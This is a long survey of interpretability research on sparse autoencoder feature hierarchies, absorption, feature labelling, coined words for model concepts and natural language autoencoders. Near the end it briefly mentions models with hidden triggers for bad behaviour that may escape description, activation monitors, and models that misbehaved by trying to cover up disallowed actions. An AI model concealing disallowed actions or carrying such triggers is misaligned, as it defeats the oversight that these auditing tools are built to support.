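*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model represents a narrow concept as the vector for a broader concept plus a difference vector at right angles to it. The reasoning starts from the premise that moving along a concept's direction should change that concept and nothing else. Turning a bird into a fish shouldn't affect whether it is an animal, so the differences between kinds of animal should have no component along the "animal" direction.

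Suppose the vector for "animal" is (2, 0, 0), "mammal" is (2, 1, 0) and "dog" is (2, 1, 1). Each narrower concept adds a component in a new direction and keeps the existing ones, so projecting any of the three vectors onto the "animal" direction gives 2. Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B using concepts from WordNet, and found that the vector for a broad concept was nearly perpendicular to the difference between that vector and the vector for a narrower concept.

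Park and colleagues used unembedding vectors, which a model compares with its final activation to score each possible next word, whereas SAEs usually decompose activations from earlier layers. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also reports that the same right angles appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Park and colleagues' method may explain some of this, because it estimates the vector for "animal" from words for all kinds of animals, including mammals. The estimates for "animal" and "mammal" therefore share data whether or not the model has a hierarchy.

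In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that the right angles disappeared when they gave each narrow concept a randomly chosen parent. This test is fairly easy to pass, because subtracting an unrelated vector leaves a difference that points partly away from that vector. They also offer a simpler explanation for the pattern. Words that are close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text, and a model of word vectors based only on this tendency produces nearly the same right angles. The model also predicts that the directions along which the vectors vary most will first separate broad groups, such as plants and animals, and then narrower ones, such as birds and fish. Gemma's vectors roughly followed this order.

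A model can therefore have a hierarchical geometry without using it to reason about categories. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) found hierarchies differently, by treating one concept as a kind of another if its vector scores highly on the other's attributes. This recovered WordNet's hierarchy of animals with an F1 score of up to 0.77. But the method's results for what a dog and a wolf have in common included "predator", and its results for a sparrow and a robin included "avian", where most people would probably say "animal" and "bird".

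If "labrador" is "dog" plus a perpendicular difference, an SAE can represent it with one feature for each part. But in the earlier example of absorption, which assumed exactly this geometry, the loss was still lower when the "dog" feature did not fire on labradors. The designs below are meant to remove that advantage or make it impossible for the feature to stay off.

### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the ordinary encoder and decoder but change the loss. Their largest SAEs have 65,536 features in a fixed order, and training works as follows:

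1. The encoder computes all the activations and keeps the strongest ones.
2. The decoder rebuilds the vector five times, using the first 2,048 features, then the first 6,144, then 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536.
3. The loss adds up the five reconstruction errors.

The first 2,048 features have to reconstruct every vector reasonably well without the rest. This favours features that apply widely and leaves narrower ones for later in the order.

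In the dog example, suppose "dog" is in the small dictionary and "labrador" appears only in the large one. If "dog" fires on a labrador, the small dictionary misses the "labrador" part, and its squared error is 1. If "labrador" has absorbed "dog", then "dog" doesn't fire, the small dictionary misses both parts, and its error is 2. The large dictionary reconstructs the labrador perfectly in both cases, so training an ordinary SAE doesn't discourage absorption.

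The same example shows why nesting encourages hedging. Trained alone, a small dictionary without a "labrador" feature tilts its "dog" direction about 13 degrees towards "labrador". In a nested SAE, training the large dictionary reduces this tilt, because tilting adds an error on ordinary dogs that the "labrador" feature can't correct. If the two dictionaries' errors have equal weight, the best compromise is a tilt of about 7 degrees. The "dog" feature now fires on every dog, but its direction still contains some "labrador".

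Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A nested dictionary of 25,000 features had features for Lily, for Sue and for female names, and its feature for female words still fired on all of them.

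They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and repeated the first-letter test. With an average of 40 active features per token, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE whose active features were limited in the same way. The nested SAE needed one feature per letter on average, and the ordinary one needed three. The nested SAE explained 70% of the variation in the activations, compared with 72% for the ordinary one, and took about 50% longer to train. Most of its scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while those of other designs often fell.

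This is a large gain for a small loss of accuracy, at least for first letters. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which builds on the design, cautions that it doesn't fully solve the problems of SAEs.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) nest the number of active features instead of the dictionary. Their SAE rebuilds a vector from its few strongest features, then from progressively more of them, and adds up the errors. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested a version that rebuilds each vector eight times, using from 64 features to all 6,144, and gives the most weight to the error with 64. Presumably this helps an SAE hold broad and narrow concepts at once because, for a picture of a labrador, the "dog" feature can fall outside the 64 strongest and still reduce the error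 when more features are used. On activations from the image model CLIP, this version left 11.2% of the variation unexplained, compared with 11.0% for an ordinary SAE. On another image model, DINOv2, it left 23.2% unexplained, compared with 20.3% for the ordinary SAE.

### A small dictionary for each broad feature

Nested SAEs contain broad and narrow features but don't say which belong together. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build this into the network, following Park and colleagues' idea that "corgi" is "dog" plus whatever distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Each broad feature has its own small SAE, which works in a space of only a few dimensions:

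1. The top-level encoder finds the k strongest broad features, such as "dog".
2. For each of these, the network projects the activation vector into that feature's small space.
3. The small SAE there chooses the single narrow feature that fits best, such as "corgi".
4. The decoder adds up the broad and narrow features to rebuild the vector.

The loss is the error of the full copy plus a tenth of the error from the broad features alone. The extra term encourages the broad features to represent something themselves rather than just switch on their small SAEs.

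In this design, "corgi" can fire only when "dog" does, so narrow features can't completely absorb the broad feature above them. Complete absorption could still happen within the top level, if that level learned both "dog" and "labrador". The network also skips the small SAEs of inactive broad features, so the extra level adds little computation.

Muchane and colleagues trained these SAEs on a billion activation vectors that Gemma-2-2B produced while processing Wikipedia articles in several languages. The SAEs reconstructed the vectors better than ordinary SAEs did. One broad feature fired on text about marriage, including the Hindi word "Shaadi" and the title of a Serbian reality show about weddings. Its narrow features included divorce and engagement. Someone looking for text about marriage might well want to find text about divorce, even though divorce isn't a kind of marriage.

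The better reconstruction may depend on having more features. When Grandien and colleagues gave all their SAEs about 6,140 features, with 64 active at once, this design left 11.5% of the variation in CLIP's activations unexplained, slightly more than an ordinary SAE. On DINOv2, it left 26.5% unexplained, compared with 20.3% for the ordinary SAE.

### Choosing one feature at a time

An ordinary encoder computes every activation directly from the original vector. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) replace this encoder with matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing. The new encoder finds the feature whose direction best matches the vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, then looks for the best match to what remains. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps or until the chosen features together reproduce the vector closely enough.

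After each subtraction, the remainder is perpendicular to the feature just selected. If the encoder selects "dog" first, it selects the next feature to match what remains, which could be the difference between a labrador and other dogs. This fits the geometry Park and colleagues describe. Costa and colleagues tested their SAE on artificial data with a known hierarchy and found that it recovered relations within and between levels better than other designs, including nested ones.

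The results on a real language model were less encouraging. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on GPT-2 small. Matching pursuit gave the most accurate reconstructions, but it had significantly more splitting and absorption than an ordinary SAE, and its features were harder to label.

The dog example suggests a reason. Suppose the dictionary already has a "labrador" feature that points halfway between the "dog" direction and the "labrador" difference. A labrador's vector has a projection of 1.41 onto this feature and only 1 onto "dog". The encoder therefore chooses "labrador" first, which accounts for the whole vector, so "dog" never fires. An encoder that chooses features in sequence picks the broad one first only if it matches the vector better than the narrow one.

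### Features that need their parents

Cao and colleagues' own design, the Tree SAE, arranges features in two or four layers and assigns each feature a parent in an earlier layer, or none. A feature's activation becomes zero whenever its parent is inactive. As in a nested SAE, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors from using only the first layer, the first two layers and so on. During training, the researchers periodically move features that have stopped firing to parents whose inputs the SAE reconstructs badly.

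They combine the two because firing together doesn't make two features related. One feature in a Tree SAE responded to times, such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. Three other features fired only when it did. Two of them were for more specific times, but the third responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", words on which the time feature happened to be weakly active. Another feature had no apparent meaning but fired on 20% of tokens, so a rule based on firing together made it the parent of many unrelated features.

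Cao and colleagues therefore add a second requirement. They train a linear probe to detect when the narrow feature fires, and treat the probe's direction as the true direction of the narrow concept. Both the parent and the child must point partly in that direction. The time feature passes this test for its two real children and fails it for the political one. This requirement is also not enough on its own, because it would favour a feature for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" over the time feature as the parent of "Monday".

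To compare designs, the researchers sampled 100 broad features from each SAE and counted how often a parent and child were both among the five features that best matched the child's probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more such pairs than the other designs. The test suits Tree SAEs because their training loss encourages the same alignment, but they also did better when the researchers ignored the built-in tree and identified pairs by how often features fired together.

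Absorption was about as low as in nested SAEs, and reconstruction was better than in either nested or ordinary SAEs, but more features never fired. Some of the built-in pairs also failed the alignment requirement, so a link in the tree doesn't guarantee that two features are related in meaning.

### What makes a hierarchy meaningful?

Each of these papers used its own tests. Grandien and colleagues instead compared six kinds of SAE using seven requirements, based partly on older research into taxonomies. The table lists the requirements and how they measured each one. Its examples use tennis as the broad concept and a tennis racket as the narrow one.

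| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Each feature has a coherent meaning | How similar the images that activate it are |
| "Tennis" is broader than "tennis racket" | Whether the images for "tennis" are less alike |
| The features under "tennis" resemble one another | How similar their typical images are |
| "Tennis" fires whenever "tennis racket" does | Share of the racket feature's firings where this is true |
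| "Tennis" is at least as active as "tennis racket" | Share of their joint firings where this is true |
| "Tennis" often fires with a narrower feature | Share of its firings where at least one narrower feature is active |
| "Tennis" gets stronger as its narrower features do | Rank correlation with the strongest of them |

They trained the SAEs on activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and a late layer of Gemma 4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images, as it processed pictures. The six kinds were an ordinary SAE with a fixed budget, the two nested designs, matching pursuit, Muchane and colleagues' design, and EWG-SAE, which divides the dictionary into groups and penalises activity in each by a different amount. They did not test Tree SAEs.

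Only Muchane and colleagues' design comes with an explicit hierarchy. For the others, the researchers linked a narrow feature to a broad one if at least 90% of the narrow feature's total activation occurred when the broad one was active. They removed features with very many narrower features linked to them, small isolated groups, and links that skipped a level. The next table shows the results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs.

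| Type of SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Features with children | Features at the third level or below | Variation unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (TopK) | 2,120 | 225 | 80 | 11.0% |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 | 13.6% |
| Nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 2 | 10.7% |
| Nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 | 11.2% |
| Muchane and colleagues | 6,137 | 361 | 0 | 11.5% |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.1% |

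Most of the hierarchies had essentially two levels. Matching pursuit gave the most accurate copies but no hierarchy, probably because subtracting one feature makes similar features less likely to fire afterwards. Ordinary SAEs did surprisingly well. About a third of their features were in a hierarchy, with broad and narrow features mostly in a sensible order. However, their broad features rarely fired alongside a narrower one, and the strengths of the two were inconsistent.

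Although the SAE with nested dictionaries works well on first letters, most features in its hierarchy were broad, and parents were no more general than their children. A broad feature without gaps is useful, but the features beneath it aren't necessarily narrower versions of the same concept.

Muchane and colleagues' design did worst on meaning. Its narrow features fired with their parent features, as the network requires, but many had no recognisable meaning, and by the researchers' measure they were nearly always more general than their parents. One broad feature responded to kitchens and living rooms, but the features beneath it had no clear connection to either. The original SAEs were trained on text and far more data, so they may not share this failure. The result does show that a network can make narrow features fire with broad ones without learning narrower versions of the same concepts.

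Nested sparsity produced the only deep hierarchy. Its second-level features were clearly more specific than its first-level ones, but features at deeper levels were hardly more specific than those at the second. About 1,700 features overlapped heavily with a sibling, firing together with it on more than half of the images that activated either one, so some of the extra levels probably contain near-duplicates.

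The designs ranked largely the same on all three models, which suggests that the training method matters more than the model here. The ranking also held when the researchers changed the 90% threshold.

### Soft absorption

Requiring a broad feature to fire in 90% of cases excludes most pairs with complete absorption. Among the remaining pairs, Grandien and colleagues found a milder problem, which they call soft absorption. In many groups, the broad feature was active but weakened as its narrower features strengthened.

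Suppose "dog" would have an activation of 1, but the encoder subtracts half the strength of "labrador" from it. If a passage hints at a labrador, giving "labrador" a strength of 0.4, the activation of "dog" is 0.8. If a passage is plainly about a labrador, giving "labrador" a strength of 1.6, the activation of "dog" falls to 0.2. A monitor that counts "dog" as present above 0.5 would detect it in the first passage but not the second. Someone who labelled the "dog" feature from its strongest activations would see few labradors and might not realise that the feature includes them.

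On average, broad and narrow features got stronger together in every kind of SAE. But every kind, including both nested designs, also had a substantial number of groups where the opposite happened. Grandien and colleagues suggest that an SAE with more active features and consistent strengths could be more useful than a sparser one with inconsistent strengths.

A weak parent isn't always a mistake. A picture may clearly show a racket but not whether the sport is tennis or squash, and "tennis" should then be weaker than "racket". The researchers therefore look at averages over many images. Soft absorption is harder to justify when the narrow concept implies the broad one, as "labrador" implies "dog".

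### Birds, eggs and pools

Two examples from the nested-sparsity SAE show how closely these hierarchies match human ones. Under "birds", the SAE had features for various kinds of bird, including chickens, and under chickens it had roosters, hens and eggs. People would recognise most of this grouping, although an egg is not a kind of chicken. The bird group also included angels, probably because they have wings and feathers.

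The other example is a broad feature for "pool", with swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards beneath it. Billiards divides into two narrower features. A swimming pool and a billiard table look nothing alike and share almost no attributes, so "pool" would score very low on category utility. Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to CLIP's training on captioned images, which places the two close together because they share a word. Nava and Wyart similarly explain hierarchies in language models by how people use words.

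The hierarchy makes this odd category less of a problem. Someone who wants swimming pools and finds the "pool" feature can look one level down for the right one, which a dictionary with only "pool" wouldn't have. But they need to know that the links between levels are reliable, and some aren't. For example, an automatic method labeled a feature for birds flying against an open sky "asheville", and the features below it in the hierarchy included ones for the moon and for plants.

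### Which level would people choose?

All seven of Grandien and colleagues' measures use activations or image similarity, not human judgments. They acknowledge that their scores don't fully capture whether a hierarchy is meaningful to people. As a partial check, they applied the measures of meaning to ImageNet's categories, which people had arranged. The narrower category scored as more specific in 94% of cases, so the specificity score reflects at least one human taxonomy.

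Even a hierarchy with a perfect score could lack the level people prefer. If it went from "animal" to "four-legged animal" to "labrador", its levels would be in the right order, but someone looking for "dog" wouldn't find it. A concept's position in the hierarchy doesn't tell us whether people prefer that level, either. Rosch's students treated "bird" and "chair" as basic even though they are at different heights in their taxonomies, and the SAE's top level contains both "birds" and "pool". Software that let readers choose "level two" would therefore give them categories of very different breadth.

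User studies could address this, but few papers on these designs include them. Grandien and colleagues describe three earlier attempts to evaluate such hierarchies without a known correct answer. Only one of these, by Wittenmayer and colleagues (2026), who devised the method for linking features, included a user study. Bussmann and colleagues relied on automatic scores and left human interpretability to future work.

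Knowing that a hierarchy makes sense to people also doesn't establish which of its levels they would use. A naming experiment like Rosch's could test this by showing people the images that activate "roosters" and recording whether they call them roosters, chickens or birds.

### Grouping features after training

Researchers can also leave the SAE unchanged and organise its features afterwards, as Grandien and colleagues did for five of their six designs. This works on existing dictionaries, and different readers can group the same features in different ways. The good results for ordinary SAEs suggest that they already contain much of what is needed.

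The main difficulty is that absorption hides the links. If "dog" never fires on labradors, a method that looks for features firing together will find no connection between the two. In the earlier example, combining "dogs, except labradors" with "labradors" would find all 50 dog passages, but this method would never produce that combination. The method can also add false links, like the one between times and political parties.

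Comparing the features' directions can recover some of what is missing. A "labrador" feature that has completely absorbed "dog" still has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to "dog". But in Bhalla and colleagues' test on colours, days and temperature, how often features fired together was a better guide than their directions.

Grandien and colleagues suggest a compromise in which researchers fix the upper part of the hierarchy before training and the SAE learns the rest. The fixed part could include the categories users name first, such as "dog", and the SAE would then learn the breeds.

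## Can better labels or new words make unfamiliar features readable?

People who use a dictionary rely on its labels, so a wrong label can make a poor match look like a good one. Even in a well-arranged hierarchy, a feature labeled "dog" might not fire on labradors, and nobody could tell that from the label. Researchers have tried writing better labels, inventing words for concepts that have none in English, and replacing the dictionary with a language model that describes activations in plain text.

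### How software writes and tests a label

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a procedure for labelling the features of SAEs trained on GPT-2:

1. A language model reads up to ten passages on which the feature is most active, plus five from each quarter of its firings, ranked from weak to strong.
2. It writes a one-sentence label.
3. A different language model reads the label and some new passages, and estimates how likely the feature is to fire on each. Up to 50 of these passages activate the feature, and another 50 are random passages that don't.
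4. The researchers compute the label's AUROC, which is the probability that a passage that activates the feature gets a higher estimate than one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect label scores 1.

The first step includes weaker activations because the strongest ones can be misleading. The "dog" feature from the example of hedging activated at 1.20 on labradors and 0.97 on other dogs. If 10 of 50 dog passages mention labradors, the ten strongest activations are all on labradors, and a language model given only those would write "labradors". That label covers only 10 of the feature's 50 firings. A test that used only the strongest quarter would hardly reveal the error, because ten of those 12 or 13 passages mention labradors. Passages from every quarter would include at least 15 about other dogs, and a language model given them would probably write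 "dogs".

A wider sample doesn't always solve the problem. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) labelled features from 40 passages spread over ten levels of activation. The labels still predicted weak activations less accurately for SAEs than for transcoders, which are related tools that predict the output of one part of a model from its input. Some SAE features may respond strongly to one thing and weakly to another, in which case no short label will fit both.

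### A wrong label with a nearly perfect score

Suppose 50 passages in a collection of 10,000 mention a dog, and 10 of those 50 mention a labrador. A feature labelled "dog" fires on the 40 passages about other dogs, because a "labrador" feature has absorbed the rest. This label's test result depends on how the tester chooses the passages.

| How the tester chooses passages | Passages | Result for the label "dog" |
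|---|---|---|
| Firings, plus random passages where the feature is silent | 40 firings, 50 others | AUROC of 1, or 0.99 if one labrador is in the sample |
| Firings, plus silent passages where a similar feature fires | 40 firings, 10 labradors | AUROC of 0.5 |
| New passages written to fit the label | 50 about dogs, 10 of them labradors | The feature fires on 40 |

The random sample has about a 5% chance of including a labrador. To find the error, someone has to collect dog passages without using the feature. They would then see that the feature's precision for "dog" is 100% but its recall is 80%.

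*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also uses the harder test in the second row, choosing features that point in a similar direction to the one being labelled. This test could detect complete absorption, since the "labrador" feature in the earlier example had a cosine similarity of 0.71 to "dog".

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes earlier uses of the test in the third row, in which a language model writes new text from the label and researchers check whether the feature fires on it. This measures recall more directly, but the result depends on what the model writes. If asked for passages about dogs, the model would probably mention labradors but might never mention an otterhound, so the researchers wouldn't notice if the feature failed to fire on otterhounds.

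### One label for many features

A label can also be accurate but too broad to identify its feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features from SAEs trained on two small language models. Researchers had labelled these features by hand, using only 235 different labels. Most of the features (82.1%) shared a label with at least one other, and 101 had the label "plural nouns".

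Picking out one of 722 features takes about 9.5 bits of information. On average, a label supplied 6.65 bits, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely features. The researchers' notes include some details that the short labels omitted. For example, some "plural nouns" features fired mainly in scientific contexts, and others in algebra.

These figures probably overstate the problem for someone searching a single dictionary. The "plural nouns" features came from both models and 18 layers, and the most common labels all concern grammar, which suggests that the researchers labelled features for a narrow set of tasks. But ten features labelled "she" came from the same place in one model. McCann expects automatic labels to overlap even more but has not measured them. They might overlap less, because automatic labels are often a full sentence, while these handwritten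 ones averaged three words.

Shared labels matter most when someone wants to switch off or strengthen a single feature. Someone who only wants to find text about plural nouns may find all 101 features with the same label useful.

McCann proposes testing whether a label distinguishes its feature from its neighbours, the features that most often fire on the same passages. A tester would take one passage where only the labelled feature fires and another where only a neighbour does, then check whether the label fits the first passage better. This would separate two overlapping "plural nouns" features, but it would miss complete absorption, where "dog" and "labrador" never fire together and so wouldn't be chosen as neighbours. Choosing neighbours with similar directions would work better in that case.

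Another approach is to penalise vague labels directly. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method for generating labels from a feature's representation, uses a language model to filter features and their existing labels. A useful but moderately broad label gets 3 points, and one that lists unrelated things or is too broad to use gets 1. The filter also treats words like "things" and "terms" as warning signs. This should make the remaining labels more informative, but it could also remove features that are coherent in an unfamiliar way. For example, the feature for animals 15 to 60 cm long would look like an unrelated list of hedgehogs, lobsters, rabbits and cats.

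For some features, no better label exists. *DECODE* (2026) describes "incoherent splitting", where two features each fire on an arbitrary subset of a category such as mathematical terms. The label "mathematical terms" is too broad for either feature, but no narrower concept fits. McCann also cites work by Heap and colleagues in which features from models with random weights got label scores similar to those of features from trained models. A high score doesn't show that a feature is useful, because a feature that always fires on one word is easy to label accurately whether or not the model has learned anything.

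### New words for machine concepts

If a feature is coherent but English has no word for it, people could invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose new words for human concepts that models need to learn and for machine concepts that people need to learn. They point out that people coin words for one another, such as "doomscroll".

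Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that a word survives only at a useful level of abstraction. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys little. Corter and Gluck's category utility similarly balances how often a category applies against how much it conveys. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also hope that new words will make researchers less likely to read their own concepts into a model. OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Calling its concept "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind people that it may differ from what they mean by sentiment. Similarly, "dog-M" would be a more cautious label for a dog feature that might not activate on labradors.

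Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the vector that the model looks up for it, using pairs of better and worse answers to prompts that contain the word. The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves as before whenever the word is absent.

They tried this on a Gemma model with three concepts:

- **Length.** A new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. The original model never met these requirements on the test questions, but with the new word it met them much more often.
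- **Diversity.** The model repeatedly guessed a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having found a randomly chosen number. Random guessing would reach 69% after ten. A word trained on varied answers from a stronger model made the guesses much more varied.
- **Quality.** The researchers trained a word on the answers that Gemma itself had scored highest and lowest. When they asked for an "extremely" good answer using this word, Gemma's average score for the results was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite.

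Length and diversity are human concepts that the researchers taught to the model. An overseer needs to learn the model's concepts, and only the quality experiment tests this. Even then, people had to read the answers to learn what the word meant. The "good" answer they examined, a tiramisu recipe, was effusive, and the opposite request produced a refusal.

People can describe an unfamiliar concept in a sentence without coining a word for it, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that this would be tiring for anything people discuss often, as if English had no word for "house". That is a good reason to name the few features an auditing team uses every week, but nobody could learn a word for each of 16 million features. A word for a feature that disappears when researchers retrain the SAE wouldn't be much use either.

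The more serious objection is that a name doesn't explain the feature. Someone who learns the word "dog-M" can refer to the feature but doesn't yet know that it skips labradors. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept this and treat naming and understanding as separate problems. They think new words help mainly with concepts just beyond what people already understand.

### Asking the model what its new word means

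In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues explored whether models can explain these words themselves. They trained new words for seven concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers, on a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma. On average, using a word moved the model's behaviour 92% of the way from its usual answers to the training examples.

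They then asked the model what each word meant. Although it had never seen a definition, it described the word for wrong answers as producing answers that lacked "complete, coherent, or meaningful" content. To test such descriptions, they used a stronger model to combine the replies to a dozen questions into one instruction, which replaced the new word in the prompt. These instructions had 83% of the effect of the training examples on average, while the model's most common one-word synonym had 25%.

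A description can pass the test by producing the right behaviour even if it gives the wrong meaning. The instruction for wrong answers was to reply with random words, misspellings or refusals. The model's answers then scored as even more wrong than the training examples, but a person reading the instruction would imagine something quite different from plausible wrong answers.

Some of the synonyms worked on models but would mean nothing to people. For example, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. An explanation can therefore use ordinary English words in a way that only models follow.

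People had chosen all seven concepts and already understood them. In another experiment, the researchers trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. This is closer to a machine concept. Requests with this word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts containing five examples. This shows that the model could learn the concept, but the researchers didn't test whether people could.

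### Teaching grandmasters to think like AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether people can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero is a chess program that became stronger than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers looked for concepts that people lacked, as follows:

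1. AlphaZero compares many possible continuations of a game. The researchers took the best continuation from a position and some worse ones, and recorded the network's activations at each step.
2. They searched for a vector v, with as few large entries as possible, that separated them. At every step t, the projection v · zₜ had to be at least as high for the best continuation as for the worse ones. (They reversed this for plans that avoid something.)
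3. They kept vectors that were teachable, meaning that another AI system improved at the relevant positions after seeing examples.
4. They kept vectors that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in those of human players.
5. They found positions that illustrated each remaining concept.

The students were four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions. They tried to find the best moves in such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then took another test. Schut and colleagues report that all four improved. The grandmasters' comments also suggested that they understood AlphaZero's plans.

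In one position, AlphaZero moves its queen away to regroup on the other side of the board, while most players would use a rook to attack Black's weakened king. AlphaZero's plan takes longer but is the only way to keep the advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the board, but say that such labels oversimplify. A player who knew only the label wouldn't know when to apply the concept. Players learned it from examples and didn't need a new word.

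This is encouraging evidence that people can begin to learn a machine's categories. But there were only four grandmasters, and practice alone might explain some of their improvement. They played more of AlphaZero's moves after training, but that doesn't prove they had learned the concept the vector represents. The result also may not extend to other concepts or other people, because these concepts had already passed a test of teachability and the students were among the best chess players in the world.

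Auditors could study a feature in the same way, by looking at passages where it fires and similar ones where it doesn't, then predicting its activity on new passages. Someone who learned the "dog" feature this way would have a good chance of noticing the missing labradors. Studying a whole dictionary this way would take too long, but it might be worthwhile for a few features that an important decision depends on.

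### Turning activations directly into text

Other tools translate activations into language without using a dictionary. LatentQA, a method by Pan and colleagues, trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what language a text is in. Karvonen and colleagues call models of this kind activation oracles. Users set the level of detail through the questions they ask, such as "Is this about a dog?" or "Which breed is it?"

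The question put to an oracle can also prompt a plausible guess. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that rewording a question could change an oracle's score by about 10%. When they asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated, made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

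Their own method needs no question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like an SAE with a written description in place of the list of active features:

1. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only this text and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². It rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate copies, and teaches the reconstructor to make better copies from them.

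An SAE learns whichever broad or narrow features lower its loss, and someone then has to name them. An NLA writes in words, so it uses human categories, and one description can include both "dog" and "labrador". It can also combine words to describe something that has no name, such as "an animal about as long as a cat".

However, the loss doesn't require the text to make sense to people. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries that another model had written, and added a penalty to keep the text readable. In some early runs without this initial training, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. The two copies could also give words private meanings, as Gemma did with "lack". To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the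 information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

A description in human words also doesn't prove that the model has human categories. An NLA could write "dog" for forty separate representations, each of a different breed.

### What the translation loses and invents

The finished NLAs accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations, so the text leaves out a substantial part of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that some information may be impossible for a model to put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to describe the trigger even when other methods can detect it. An NLA also doesn't reveal the shape of a representation, such as the curve Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to track the length of a line.

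NLA descriptions can also include made-up details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes one that attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that didn't contain them. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a specific source that the text never mentioned.

An NLA can write at any level of detail, but its broad claims were more reliable than its specific ones. The Korean text really was about historical records, and even the false details were usually related to the subject. In the running example, a reader should trust "this is about a dog" more than "this is about a labrador called Max".

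Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training. Readers can check claims about a prompt against the prompt, but they have no such check for claims about what the model is planning.

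Changing a model's activations provides some evidence about its plans. According to an NLA's description in one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time. The plan was therefore at least partly real, though the result doesn't confirm every detail of the description.

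NLAs generate about 500 tokens for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use them on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The Jacobian lens is simpler and translates an activation into a list of words from the model's vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, partly by filtering out spurious words. A list of single words is harder to embellish than a paragraph, but it can't describe a concept that takes a phrase to express.

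Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted from seeking a full understanding of neural networks, by breaking them into interpretable components, to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar move away from complete reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's team.

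Lindsey argues that the loss of visible reasoning makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The team also investigates cases where models misbehaved, for example by trying to cover up disallowed actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

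## What does a mismatch cost people who monitor and audit models?

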